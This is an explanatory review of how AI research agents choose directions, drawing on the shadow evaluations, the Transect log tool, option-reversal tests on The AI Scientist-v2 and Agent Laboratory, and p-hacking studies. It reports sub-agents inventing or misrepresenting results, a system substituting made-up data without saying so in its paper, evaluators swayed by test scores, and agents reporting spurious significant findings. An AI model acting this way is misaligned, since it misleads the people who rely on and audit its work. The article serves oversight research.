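| H3-11 | A parallel hybrid funnel | −0.21 | Discarded |
| H3-12 | Low-rank attention in all ten blocks of the last stage | +0.12 | Kept |
| H3-13 | Low-rank attention in more stages | −0.26 | Discarded |
| H3-14 | A different rank for each block | −0.24 | Discarded |
| H3-15 | Only some of the summaries used | −0.37 | Discarded |
| H3-16 | Full attention added alongside | −0.13 | Discarded |
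| H3-17 | A different formula for the attention weights | −0.17 | Discarded |
| H3-18 | Attention weights computed without comparing channels | −0.52 | Discarded |

During the run of failures after H3-12, the agent repeatedly wrote that this line of work was exhausted. It used phrases such as "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", where an operator is the calculation by which channels exchange information. But on the next turn it proposed another variation on low-rank attention.

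The agent did eventually pivot. H3-18 used a different operator, crashed on launch because of an unused component, and ran after the agent made a one-line fix. It finished 0.52 points below the champion, and the team then stopped the programme. The record therefore shows that the agent pivoted several experiments after writing that it intended to, and tried the new direction only once.

Safdar and Saadeldin think the appeal of a small, easily evaluated change outweighed the agent's instructions to itself. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found something similar in a much simpler setting, bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts. In 89 per cent of cases, the model's written reasoning correctly identified the option that a standard exploration formula favoured. The paper calls the failure to act on such reasoning a knowing-doing gap.

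A bandit problem has a known right answer, though, and nobody knows whether an earlier pivot would have helped the vision transformer. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) objects that evidence for the gap comes mostly from single decisions of that kind, or from comparisons with a reference player that has information the agent lacks. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Its models mentioned exploring in 92 per cent of their reasoning traces and reliably acted on the intention, but they explored badly, staying close to what they had already tried. On that reading, the vision transformer agent may have regarded sparse selection or a new weighting formula as a real departure, when an outside reader sees the same family.

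By "pivot", the agent may have meant a plan for later, to follow only if one more variation failed. It had written contingent plans before, such as going back to an earlier branch if progress stalled. But none of the log template's seven fields carried a next step from one entry to the next, so the template had no mechanism for putting a plan into effect. By contrast, *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes a research loop with checkpoints at which the agent summarises its record and starts a new line of research. That agent changed direction several times, although it too eventually stopped improving.

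*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case of a stated reason that didn't decide the choice. An agent trying to speed up a small program rejected a promising idea because of a mistaken cost comparison. In a later turn it corrected the mistake and worked out what the idea would require, but it still declined to try it, this time because the change seemed too complex and risky. Either the original objection had never been needed for the rejection, or the worry about risk had replaced it.

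### Workflow or model?

Safdar and Saadeldin divide the agent's habits between the workflow they built and the language model itself. The ratings are their own judgements.

| Habit | Share due to the workflow | Share due to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always building on the champion | Primary | Minor |
| No rival designs in parallel | Primary | None |
| Keeping or discarding against one champion | Primary | None |
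| Sweeping one setting at a time | Moderate | Minor |
| Adjusting settings rather than structure | Moderate | Moderate |
| Caution after a bold failure | None | Primary |
| Returning to familiar papers | None | Primary |

Their main evidence for the workflow is that the agent proposed code changes far more often once it had access to the literature. In Phase 1, 2 of 42 hypotheses changed the code, and the rest changed only settings. In Phase 1b, with the same model, 16 of 21 changed the code. They add that the agent had thought of backtracking but the loop didn't support it, and that it retried some failed training methods after the team moved it to a new dataset.

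As evidence that the model was partly responsible, they point out that the agent stayed cautious when bolder ideas were allowed and repeatedly used the same well-known papers, although nobody had told it to prefer them.

The jump in code changes is weaker evidence than it looks. When the team gave the agent access to the literature, they also authorised code editing, told it to look for new mechanisms and required a citation for each idea. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of most of these changes. They also list code editing among the Phase 1 tools, but according to their record of interventions, the team permitted it only at the transition. If the agent lacked permission before then, much of the jump shows only that it followed instructions.

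More importantly, the commit-or-discard rule was the same before and after the transition, so the jump can't show that the rule caused the greedy behaviour, which is the main claim. The jump does show that people could redirect the agent by changing its tools and instructions.

The rule also explains some of the habits better than others. It determines which changes survive, so it accounts almost by definition for the single champion, but it doesn't determine what the agent proposes. H3-17 and H3-18 faced exactly the same test, and the agent was free to propose a new operator five experiments earlier. At first sight, then, the rule can't explain why the agent tried another low-rank variation rather than a new operator, because it applied equally to both.

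It could still have had an indirect effect. On its first attempt, a new operator must beat a champion that the agent has refined through dozens of experiments, while a small variation starts out almost as good as the champion. An agent that takes this into account will prefer small variations. This also weakens the case for blaming the model for its caution, because permission to be bold did not make a bold idea any more likely to pass the test.

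### Evidence from controlled comparisons

Li kept the model fixed and changed the acceptance rule. On one task, which was to tune the settings of a standard prediction method, greedy search and simulated annealing reached average test scores of 0.9314 and 0.9313. The proposals ended up in the same narrow range under both rules, and also when Li assigned three agents to search different regions. A conventional optimiser found good settings outside that range that none of the agents had tried. This suggests that the model's bias toward certain designs can narrow a search whatever the acceptance rule. But the tasks were small, with three runs per condition, and the annealing rule rarely accepted a worse result, so the two rules differed less in practice than in principle.

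A broader comparison suggests the opposite. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran six research strategies on 18 machine-learning tasks, using the same model and code editor throughout and three runs of each combination. It measured breadth by grouping similar versions of the code and dividing the number of groups by the number of working experiments. A loop that kept only improvements scored lowest, at 0.034, while an evolutionary strategy modelled on AlphaEvolve scored 0.080. With about 80 working experiments per run, that is roughly three groups for the loop and six or seven for the evolutionary strategy.

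So the scaffold can more than double the variety of what one model tries. But the strategies differed in their prompts and memory as well as their selection rules, so the result can't be attributed to the selection rule alone. Greedy search also doesn't always stay close to the original code. On average, the greedy loop moved more than twice as far from it as the evolutionary loop did, and its final results were better.

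Memory is another possible cause, and it tends to be overlooked when causes are divided into workflow and model. Tan and colleagues took runs that had stalled on a programming-contest problem and continued them with some agents keeping their whole history and others starting afresh with only the best program so far. Over the next ten proposals per agent, the typical edit was 6 lines with the history and 40 without it. The model and instructions were the same in both cases, so they don't explain the difference.

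From Phase 2, the vision transformer agent had to read the full log at the start of every session. By Phase 3 the log held dozens of failed ideas and a long series of successes built on one champion, and reading it may have led the agent to keep proposing similar experiments. Safdar and Saadeldin credit the log and a summary of it with making later proposals more coherent, so these records may have both helped the search and narrowed it.

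A single run can't show which habits are typical, either. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, ran the same agent eight times on one task and got final scores from 68.3 to 100. They mapped the submitted programs by similarity and found that each run tended to stay in one region, which they call an idea basin. If the vision transformer run were restarted from the same brief, the agent might settle on something other than low-rank attention and fill the log with equally reasonable motivations for it.

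### The comparison that would settle it

Safdar and Saadeldin propose running several versions of their loop on the same problem. An experiment to explain the last ten hypotheses should start every version from the H3-12 design and the same log. Some runs would keep the commit-or-discard rule, and others would maintain three champions and rotate among them. Within each group, half the agents would read the full log and half would see only the designs. The brief would stay fixed. Each combination would need several runs because of the spread Cai and colleagues found, and the whole set would need repeating with at least one other model.

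The test should measure how often the next proposals leave the low-rank family, which independent readers could judge without seeing the scores. Final accuracy won't do, because agents can reach similar scores by very different routes. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that different search rules made very little difference to a coding agent's performance over 24 hours, but the rules may still have changed what the agent proposed. If proposals spread out under the three-champion rule whichever model is running, the rule was a cause. If they stay narrow under both rules and widen when the log is removed, memory is the better explanation. If one model stays narrow under every condition and another doesn't, the narrowness comes from the model.

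Part of this could be done by replaying the moment after H3-12 many times, which would need almost none of the original computing time because the agent writes its proposal before any training starts. The replays would test how the wording of the rule and the contents of the log affect the next idea. Only full runs would show the slower effect, in which the rule decides which designs survive for the agent to build on.

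### Causes outside the motivation field

Suppose the logged reason for H3-17 was that the existing formula spread attention over too many channels and a new one would concentrate it (the wording is invented). That reason could be entirely faithful and still not explain why the agent was choosing among variations on H3-12. If the commit-or-discard rule kept the agent working on those variations, none of the logged reasons included the main cause of the direction, even though each was true.

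More detailed motivations wouldn't fix this. An agent justifying one idea has little reason to mention a rule that applies to all of them, and it may have no way of knowing that the length of its log affects the size of its edits. The operator has to separately store the brief and workflow instructions in force at each decision, along with the exact history the agent had read. For the first experiment of Phase 3, the log template has a field for the paper that supports sparse attention, but none for the revised brief that had just listed sparse attention as an option.

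## Agents given the questions of two unpublished papers

The vision transformer agent could compare each new design's accuracy with the best so far. An agent with an open-ended question has no such number, so it must judge when a direction has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set up two such runs and read the logs to find out why both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours.

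### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a strong paper that isn't public yet, then ask the paper's own authors to grade the result as conference reviewers. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question. Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Their authors worded the questions without hinting at a promising approach and helped set the budgets.

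One paper, which the team calls Personas, studies whether researchers can measure and control stable patterns in a language model's behaviour by changing its weights, the numbers set during training. The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether these traits are independent, and at least one test of whether they affect behaviour it hadn't trained for.

The other paper, TabPFN, is about models that classify the rows of a table by reading labelled examples, with no retraining. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm only when such a shift harms accuracy. The detector also had to use some property specific to these models.

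Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each started with five days, $3,000 for model calls and separate credit for graphics processors. Each agent could search the web, check its remaining time and money, send drafts to AI reviewers, and start sub-agents, which are additional model sessions that each handle one job. During the runs, people fixed a software bug, extended the deadline to six days and asked for clearer writing, but they did not suggest a direction.

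The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments. The original authors still rejected both papers, giving Personas 2 out of 6 and TabPFN 1 out of 6.

### How the options narrowed

In pilot runs, agents settled on an approach too quickly. For the main runs, the team therefore barred agents from starting to write during the first 48 hours unless a sub-agent rated their exploration sufficient.

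The Personas agent planned to evaluate three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It tested one, saw some basic positive results, disregarded the other two and stopped exploring after about five hours. It had also planned to report, as its main finding, that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviour. When an early test showed no such effect, the agent dropped the claim and used its computing time to show that the negative result held for other models. After it declared the paper finished, the team gave it another day. It then tried a new method in a nine-hour test, which failed.

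The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. More than a hundred hours remained before the original deadline, but it never revised its approach again. Instead, it argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a negative-results paper. It took the paper through ten rounds of AI review, and each ended in a weak reject.

Neither agent was short of money. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that their final spending on model calls was $1,130 and $1,235.

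### Explanations that fit the logs

The timelines are clear, but they fit several explanations of why each agent stopped looking.

Fixation on the first approach fits the Personas run, in which the agent tried only one of the three methods on its list. It fits the TabPFN run less well, because that agent tried six. If the TabPFN agent was fixated on anything, it was the negative conclusion it reached afterwards. The Personas agent's attempt on the last day also counts against strong fixation, because the agent took up a new method after days of work on another, although only after people had reopened a project it considered finished.

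The agents may also have treated underpowered tests, which are too small to detect a real effect reliably, as refutations. Kirgis and colleagues found that both agents rejected reasonable hypotheses on the basis of small datasets and weak methods, and that they always began with the most ambitious one. Suppose an agent has three sound ideas and tests them from boldest to safest, and each test has a 30 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (the figures are invented). The chance that it wrongly drops the two boldest is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. The agent may end up with its least interesting idea because of the order of its tests, even if it has no preference for safe ideas. David Africa, who co-wrote the Personas paper, reported that during the run the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

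Africa's review directly supports this explanation. The agent had failed to produce the harmful behaviour it was trying to study, and he largely blamed its small, hand-made training texts, since such behaviour is hard to elicit anyway. The negative result may therefore show only that the test was weak.

The evidence from TabPFN is mixed. Viet Nguyen, an author of that paper, wrote in his review that in his experience the signals the agent tried don't work. The agent may therefore have been right to drop them, even though its tests were small. Its clearer mistake was to conclude from a few failures that no signal inside the model could help.

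The brief may have encouraged that conclusion. It required a paper and gave the agent no way to abstain, and Kirgis and colleagues accept that this may have led to the negative-results paper. A general claim that no detector can exist looks more like a contribution than a list of six failures does. But the requirement doesn't explain why the agent stopped trying new approaches with most of its time left. The habit of drawing large conclusions from little evidence also appeared in a task that didn't require a paper. When the team asked another model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold using the pilot logs, it made broad changes based on a single observation.

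The agents may also have lost context they needed. A conflict between OpenClaw and Anthropic's models repeatedly crashed the sessions. The team's fix started a new session each time and pointed the agent to its project files, with a short summary of the error. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and 5 times in the Personas run. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets mattered much, because the two runs failed in similar ways despite having different numbers of resets. But two runs on different questions are weak evidence for this.

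The timing of the resets is a better guide. The Personas agent had stopped exploring by hour five. If the resets were evenly spaced, which they may not have been, that run would have had one about every 29 hours, so the first would have come after the exploration ended. The TabPFN run would have had one about every ten hours, so a reset could easily have fallen within the fourteen hours in which the agent rejected its six approaches. An operator could check this by comparing the times of the resets and the rejections.

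Context compaction can cause similar losses without a crash. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the agents' growing neglect of their instructions to it, including neglect of the exploration rules, which both agents had acknowledged early on. However, five hours is very early for an agent to lose track of a rule, and this rule had an exception. If a sub-agent rated the Personas agent's exploration as sufficient, the operator needs to know why.

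The broadest explanation is poor judgement, which Kirgis and colleagues emphasise. The agents had plenty of warning that their papers were weak, because their own reviewing sub-agent never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and its criticisms overlapped heavily with those the human experts made later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Unlike the commit-or-discard loop, their scaffold let them start afresh by giving the question to a sub-agent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did so.

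However, the warnings were milder than the experts' verdicts. The reviewing sub-agent mostly returned a weak reject, and one external tool recommended accepting early drafts. An agent that trusted these reviews could reasonably have expected revision to be enough. Kirgis and colleagues think better-calibrated reviews might have led the agents to change approach. If so, the lenient reviews were one cause of the choice, and "poor judgement" doesn't fully explain it.

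### One set of logs, several diagnoses

Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports that the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs and that the coauthors still disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity. Others suspect epistemic lock-in, in which an agent keeps an early conclusion despite later evidence against it. The paper also lists myopia and functional fixedness (the inability to see a new use for something familiar), and some coauthors see failures of reasoning and logic.

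Kirgis and colleagues use the phrase "creative problem solving" because it describes what the task required, whereas the other terms describe mechanisms. That is a sensible choice for a paper on what agents can do, but the phrase doesn't explain why an agent fails. The agent might have no further ideas, or its history might keep it from looking for any.

More hours with the same logs may not end the disagreement, but reruns could narrow it:

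| Proposed cause | Change to make in a rerun | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Early lock-in | Give the results to a fresh agent, without the history | It tries a different approach |
| Lack of creativity | The same change | It proposes nothing new |
| Underpowered tests | Repeat the rejected tests with more and better data | Some approaches work, and the agent keeps them |
| No way to abstain | Let the agent report that it found no answer | It drops the general negative claim |
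| Lost context | Restore the full history just before the choice | It returns to an option it had dropped |
| Lenient reviews | Replace "weak reject" with "strong reject" | It abandons the approach |

Tan and colleagues saw agents make larger edits without their history, which is some reason to take lock-in seriously. But a larger edit to a contest program isn't necessarily a better research idea.

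The analysts' expectations may also have influenced the diagnosis. Kirgis and colleagues say that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into a runaway superintelligence. They acknowledge that this could have affected the design and their interpretation, and that they may have more readily noticed failures they expected.

They had also surveyed twelve coauthors before sharing any results. Seven predicted that a failure would come mainly from a lack of creativity and judgement, which is close to the paper's eventual diagnosis. This could mean that the coauthors understood the agents well, or that they found what they were looking for. On another question, nine expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen in the main runs. Anyone can check that prediction against the logs, which would show a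 crash loop but have no comparable entry for a lack of creativity.

The TabPFN paper was still unpublished when the study came out in August, so the team withheld the detailed logs of the agent given that paper's question. Outside readers therefore could not check that run as thoroughly as the other.

### The same question with GPT-5.6 Sol

Before the runs, eleven of the twelve coauthors thought a better scaffold would or might fix this kind of failure. In Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, an outside expert similarly argues that tighter constraints on the agent could solve some of the problems.

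To check this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the scaffold OpenAI makes for its own models. The agent had the same amount of time and money. If the agent stopped early, the software restarted it and gave it a new review of its draft.

The result was another negative finding, with underpowered experiments and no novel contribution. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the failures recurred. However, the agent took a different route. It spent most of its time trying different hypotheses and began to scale up one candidate only after using most of its money. It spent all of the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly a hundred hours left.

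This makes session resets a less likely explanation for the negative paper, because the crashes had come from combining OpenClaw with Anthropic's models. It also suggests that an agent can produce a negative paper without settling early on one approach. The rerun kept the demand for a paper, so it doesn't test whether that demand mattered. It also doesn't rule out that the question is simply very hard. Because both the model and the scaffold changed and there was only one rerun, its differences from the first run can't be attributed to either change.

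### How Transect labels a run

Reading such logs by hand is slow, and several tools now help analyze finished runs. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) present one developed at the UK AI Security Institute with Meridian Labs. Several of these researchers also worked on the shadow evaluations.

Their example is a related run on the TabPFN question, again in OpenClaw but with the older Claude Opus 4.7. People sent the agent 57 messages, many about permissions and tools. None of the five runs Kirgis and colleagues list in their study used Opus 4.7, so this analysis can't explain the Opus 4.8 agent's choices.

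Transect puts two kinds of information on one timeline. It takes events such as compactions, messages from people and sub-agent launches directly from the log. It also uses a language model, the judge, to label the agent's activity, choosing from a fixed list with definitions. Here the list had ten research activities, including hypothesising, debugging and writing up, plus "other".

The judge gave one main label to each of the main agent's 580 outputs, reading each with up to three outputs before and after it. It did this five times, and Transect kept the most frequent label for each output. The judge also labelled the outputs from a list of activities specific to the TabPFN task. Merging neighbouring outputs with the same label from this list produced 129 phases.

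The report shows how much the five passes disagreed. If four passes choose "reflecting" and one chooses "hypothesising", Transect keeps "reflecting", and four of the ten pairs of labels disagree. All five passes agreed on the research activity for 474 of the 580 outputs, or about 82 per cent.

That agreement shows that the judge is fairly consistent, but not that the labels are right. Suppose an output describes a bug fix at length and mentions a new idea in its last sentence. The judge can give only one main label, so it may choose "debugging" all five times, and the idea won't appear on the timeline. A panel of different models, which Transect also supports, could make the same mistake because every model would follow the same instructions. This run used a single judge, Opus 4.7, which was also the agent's model. Human experts would have to label a sample independently to find out how often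 the labels are wrong.

The accuracy of the labels matters for the most striking result. The judge labelled only two of the 580 outputs "hypothesising", compared with 56 "reflecting" and 27 "evidence interpretation". Pilditch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have done little hypothesising, or that the judge may have missed it where it was brief or mixed with other work.

One detail supports the second explanation. Both "hypothesising" labels are on outputs where the agent was planning theoretical results for a detector it had already proposed, yet no earlier output has the label. The judge may have missed the original proposal, or the idea may have come from a sub-agent or from reasoning outside the recorded text.

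Transect's counts of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, fit the first explanation better. On its measure of new work, self-review and writing took about three quarters of 14.5 million tokens, while developing ideas for a solution took about 22,000. These counts depend on the same kind of labels, but the gap is too large for a moderate number of labelling mistakes to close. The counts don't show why the agent used so few tokens on ideas. Pilditch and colleagues suggest that it may have preferred manageable tasks, that the scaffold may have supported scientific work poorly, or that the transcript may omit some of the reasoning.

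They also suggest making agents compare several methods before drafting. The 48-hour rule in the main runs had a similar purpose but did not keep those agents exploring. A new requirement would probably need a check that a sub-agent can't waive.

### What sub-agents and compactions can hide

Sub-agents generated 89 per cent of the almost 13 million tokens in the Opus 4.7 run, but the activity labels cover only the main agent's outputs. Transect also labels each sub-agent, but by default it bases the label on the instructions the sub-agent received. If the main agent asked for a literature survey and the sub-agent spent its time debugging, the label would still describe a survey.

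This makes it hard to trace a choice of direction that depended on a sub-agent's report. Pilditch and colleagues tried to trace connections between sessions by matching each file that one session read with an earlier write by another. They found 922 matches, about two thirds of them in the folder for the paper, but the purpose of 558 remained unclear. A match shows only that an agent opened a file, and the agent may not have used the contents. To reconstruct a rejected direction, the operator would also need the version of the file that the agent read and the text that the sub-agent returned, and Pilditch and colleagues recommend recording both.

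A sub-agent's false report could lead the main agent to drop a good direction. In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which sub-agents invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check its sub-agents' work, caught all five. If it had missed one, it could have dropped an approach because of a false result and still reported its reason faithfully.

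Transect found eight compactions in the Opus 4.7 run, but their effect is harder to determine. A new phase began within three steps of three of them and within ten steps of a fourth. However, the run had 129 phases across 580 outputs, so the activity changed every four or five outputs on average, and a change soon after a compaction isn't good evidence that the compaction caused it.

The summary might affect the agent's direction more seriously by leaving out an untried method. The agent would then continue its current work and never return to the method, so no change of direction would be visible. To find such omissions, the operator would have to save each summary and compare it with the text it replaced. The operator could then restore a missing option to the summary and rerun the agent from that point to see whether the omission had made a difference.

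## Experiments that change the options put before AI scientist systems

Researchers can change an agent's options by restoring a lost one and rerunning the agent, or by writing the whole list themselves. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, wrote the lists for two open-source systems. They changed the order of the options, or the scores attached to them, and recorded what the systems picked. They first released the study in September 2025 and published a revised version in October 2026.

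One of the systems was The AI Scientist-v2, which grows a tree of experiments and has a language model pick the best. The other, Agent Laboratory, takes a research idea through a literature review, experiments and a report, with as much human help as the user wants. Luo and colleagues looked for four faults: poor choice of benchmarks (datasets for comparing methods), data leakage (using test data to build the model under test), misuse of metrics, and selection of results after the fact.

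Luo and colleagues invented a task because a language model may have read about existing datasets in training, which would have spoiled the tests. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. Under one possible rule, a row is accepted only if it has exactly three triangles, a red shape in fourth place and an even number of squares. The systems had to develop a method for predicting the labels, test it and write a paper.

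### Which four benchmarks?

For the first test, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty by varying the rule, the number of different symbols and the length of the rows. They gave the datasets random names, shuffled the list and printed a "state of the art" accuracy beside each one for comparison. These accuracies were higher for the easier datasets. The system had to pick four datasets from the list.

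Agent Laboratory chose from the list in 945 of 1,000 runs. In 779 of those, or 82.4 per cent, it took the first four datasets listed. A system picking four at random would do that about once in 4,845 runs. It didn't favour easy or hard datasets. When Luo and colleagues removed the accuracy figures and ran Agent Laboratory another 1,000 times, it still took the first four in 79.6 per cent of the runs where it chose from the list.

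The instructions asked the system to justify its picks by the benchmarks' characteristics and the strengths of its own algorithm. A justification that followed those instructions would have left out list position, the main cause of the choice. The shoppers in the stocking experiment didn't mention position either.

The AI Scientist-v2 behaved differently. Luo and colleagues had it generate 1,000 ideas with the accuracy figures and 1,000 without them, and about a third of the ideas named specific benchmarks.

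| Difficulty of the chosen benchmarks | Figures shown (350 ideas) | Figures removed (308 ideas) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

Nearly half of the choices went to the easiest level when the figures were included, but without them the choices were close enough to even that chance could easily explain the differences. Hiding the figures would therefore help with The AI Scientist-v2 but do almost nothing for Agent Laboratory.

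Luo and colleagues call the second pattern consistent with opportunistic planning, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. The original instructions also told the system to show improvements on the figures, so removing every mention of them removed that goal too. Either change could have shifted the choices. A high figure also leaves less room for improvement, so these benchmarks were not obviously the best choice for a system trying to beat the record, and the system may simply have favoured high numbers.

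### Reversing the test scores

Machine-learning researchers usually split their data three ways. They fit a model on the training set, compare versions on the validation set, and use the test set once, at the end, to estimate how the chosen version will perform on new data. If they instead choose the version with the best test score, that score is no longer a fair estimate, because that version probably scored well partly by luck.

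Both systems use a language model as an evaluator to decide which experimental result to report or build on. Luo and colleagues took 20 research projects and selected five results from each. Result 1 had the best scores on all three sets and result 5 the worst. They then made a second version of each group with only the test scores reversed, so that result 1 had the worst and result 5 the best. An evaluator that ignored test scores would choose the same way in both versions. Each system made 200 choices per version.

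| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist-v2 never chose result 5 in the original version, but chose it almost half the time when that result had the best test score. Agent Laboratory also chose result 5 more often, but the increase was smaller.

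This is possible because the scaffold in both systems shows the test scores to the evaluator. Withholding the scores until after the evaluator chooses would remove their influence on the choice without changing the model.

The experiment shows that the test scores changed the evaluator's choice, but not how the evaluator used them. It may have been trying to make the research look good, or it may have avoided, as a careful judge might, a result with an excellent validation score and a poor test score because that combination can be a sign of a bug.

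### Why changing the options can show a cause

Suppose an operator has a single log from the original version, in which the system picked result 1. That result had the best training, validation and test scores, and the evaluator may also have written approvingly about the method. Any of these could explain the choice, and rereading the log can't show which one did, because they all favor result 1. The reversed version changes only the test scores, so if the system's choices shift by more than chance would explain, the test scores caused the shift.

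Shuffling the benchmarks separates the effect of list position from the effect of difficulty. A hard dataset is then as likely to come first as an easy one, so difficulty can't explain a preference for the first four.

These experiments address the last of the four questions in the weekend example, what would have changed the outcome, without relying on the agent's stated reasons. But they answer it only as a rate across many trials. Agent Laboratory chose result 5 in 20 of the 200 reversed trials, compared with 2 of the 200 original ones. The reversal therefore probably accounts for about 18 of those 20 choices, but the data don't show which 18.

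### The tests for leakage and misused metrics

To detect leakage, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the answers in the test data. A method that has learned the true rule should then score about 80 or 70 per cent, and a clearly higher score suggests that the system used the test answers.

They found no clear evidence of this, but they did find that The AI Scientist-v2 used only part of the supplied data or made up its own in five of its 20 runs. In four of those five, it reported an accuracy above 97 per cent. Agent Laboratory did much the same in two of 20 runs. In one of them, it gave faster training or prototyping in its log as the reason for using invented data, but didn't mention the substitution in the finished paper. An operator could have learned of the substitution and the stated reason for it from the log, but not from the paper.

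For the metrics test, Luo and colleagues defined two equally valid measures of accuracy, one that gives more weight to rows with many different shapes and one that gives more weight to rows with many different colours. They then mislabelled some test rows so that one measure came out lower.

When the shape measure came first in the prompt, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less flattering one. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 runs and the shape measure alone in three. The order affected which measures the system reported, but it didn't simply report whichever came first, since it never reported the colour measure alone. In the runs with the shape measure first, the logs show that the system made the choice in its initial plan, before it had any results, so flattering results can't have caused it. The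 AI Scientist-v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used others, such as training loss, instead.

### What an auditor can find with the logs

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could detect such faults after the fact. They gave this auditor written rules for recognising each fault and a set of cases, half of which contained that fault. The revised study added a fifth fault, undisclosed changes to the dataset. With only the paper and the task description, the auditor was right in 53.7 per cent of cases, barely better than guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it was right in 81.5 per cent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that were correct, rose from 0.42 to 0.81.

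Their first round, in 2025, covered only the original four faults. Overall accuracy was somewhat lower, at 51.4 per cent without the logs and code and 74.0 per cent with them, and the gain varied by fault.

| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
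| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |

Detection of leakage improved most, probably because the code shows which data the system used for training. The logs include experiments that the paper leaves out, so the auditor can check for selection after the fact by comparing the reported result with the others. Benchmark choice was the easiest fault to judge without logs, perhaps because the auditor already had the list of available benchmarks. But even with the logs, the auditor wrongly flagged 42 per cent of the clean cases for benchmark choice.

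These figures may overstate how well an auditor would do on an unfamiliar run. Natural examples of leakage and metric misuse were too rare to use, so Luo and colleagues planted these faults. For leakage, they edited the code and then altered the logs to match, which guaranteed that the logs contained evidence of the fault. The auditor also had rules for the particular faults it was looking for. Luo and colleagues say it isn't a general-purpose scientific auditor.

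This kind of audit also tests something different from the reversed-score experiment. The auditor can see that a system ran five experiments and reported the one with the best test score. But if that experiment also had the best validation score, the auditor can't tell from the log alone which score the evaluator relied on.

Other work supports checking papers against the records behind them. *FARS* (2026) describes an automated research system running at scale. People compared every claim in the system's papers with the code, logs and raw outputs, and found numbers they couldn't trace and code that didn't match the paper's description. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison, in which researchers corrupt claims in reports, for example by changing a sample size or adding a validation step that never took place. The same auditor then checks the reports with and without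 the record of the run.

Automated reviewers that see only the paper can be easy to fool. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI review systems accepted up to 82 per cent of papers that agents had fabricated without running any experiments.

### Tests on newer agents

Luo and colleagues tested systems from 2025, and the models in them are now old. In the first round, The AI Scientist-v2 wrote code with OpenAI's o3-mini because the system's default model was no longer available. The 82.4 per cent figure therefore may not apply to current agents. The method still carries over, and researchers have applied versions of it to newer agents.

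In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) changed the data instead of the list of options. They gave agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". An analysis fixed in advance would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance about 5 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54 per cent of the time, and GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88 per cent.

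To find out whether an agent's choice of analysis depends on the results, Gunsilius and colleagues reset the agent and rerun it on many subsamples of the data. They also run the original analysis on each subsample. They then calculate a selection multiplier:

λ = (how often the agent picks the analysis when its result looks favourable) / (how often it picks the analysis overall)

A multiplier λ of 1 means that favourable results make no difference to which analysis the agent picks. In an invented example, suppose the agent picks an analysis on 60 per cent of favourable subsamples and 30 per cent of all subsamples, so λ is 60/30 = 2. If the original p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong when there is no real effect, was 0.03, Bayes' rule gives a corrected value of 2 × 0.03 = 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

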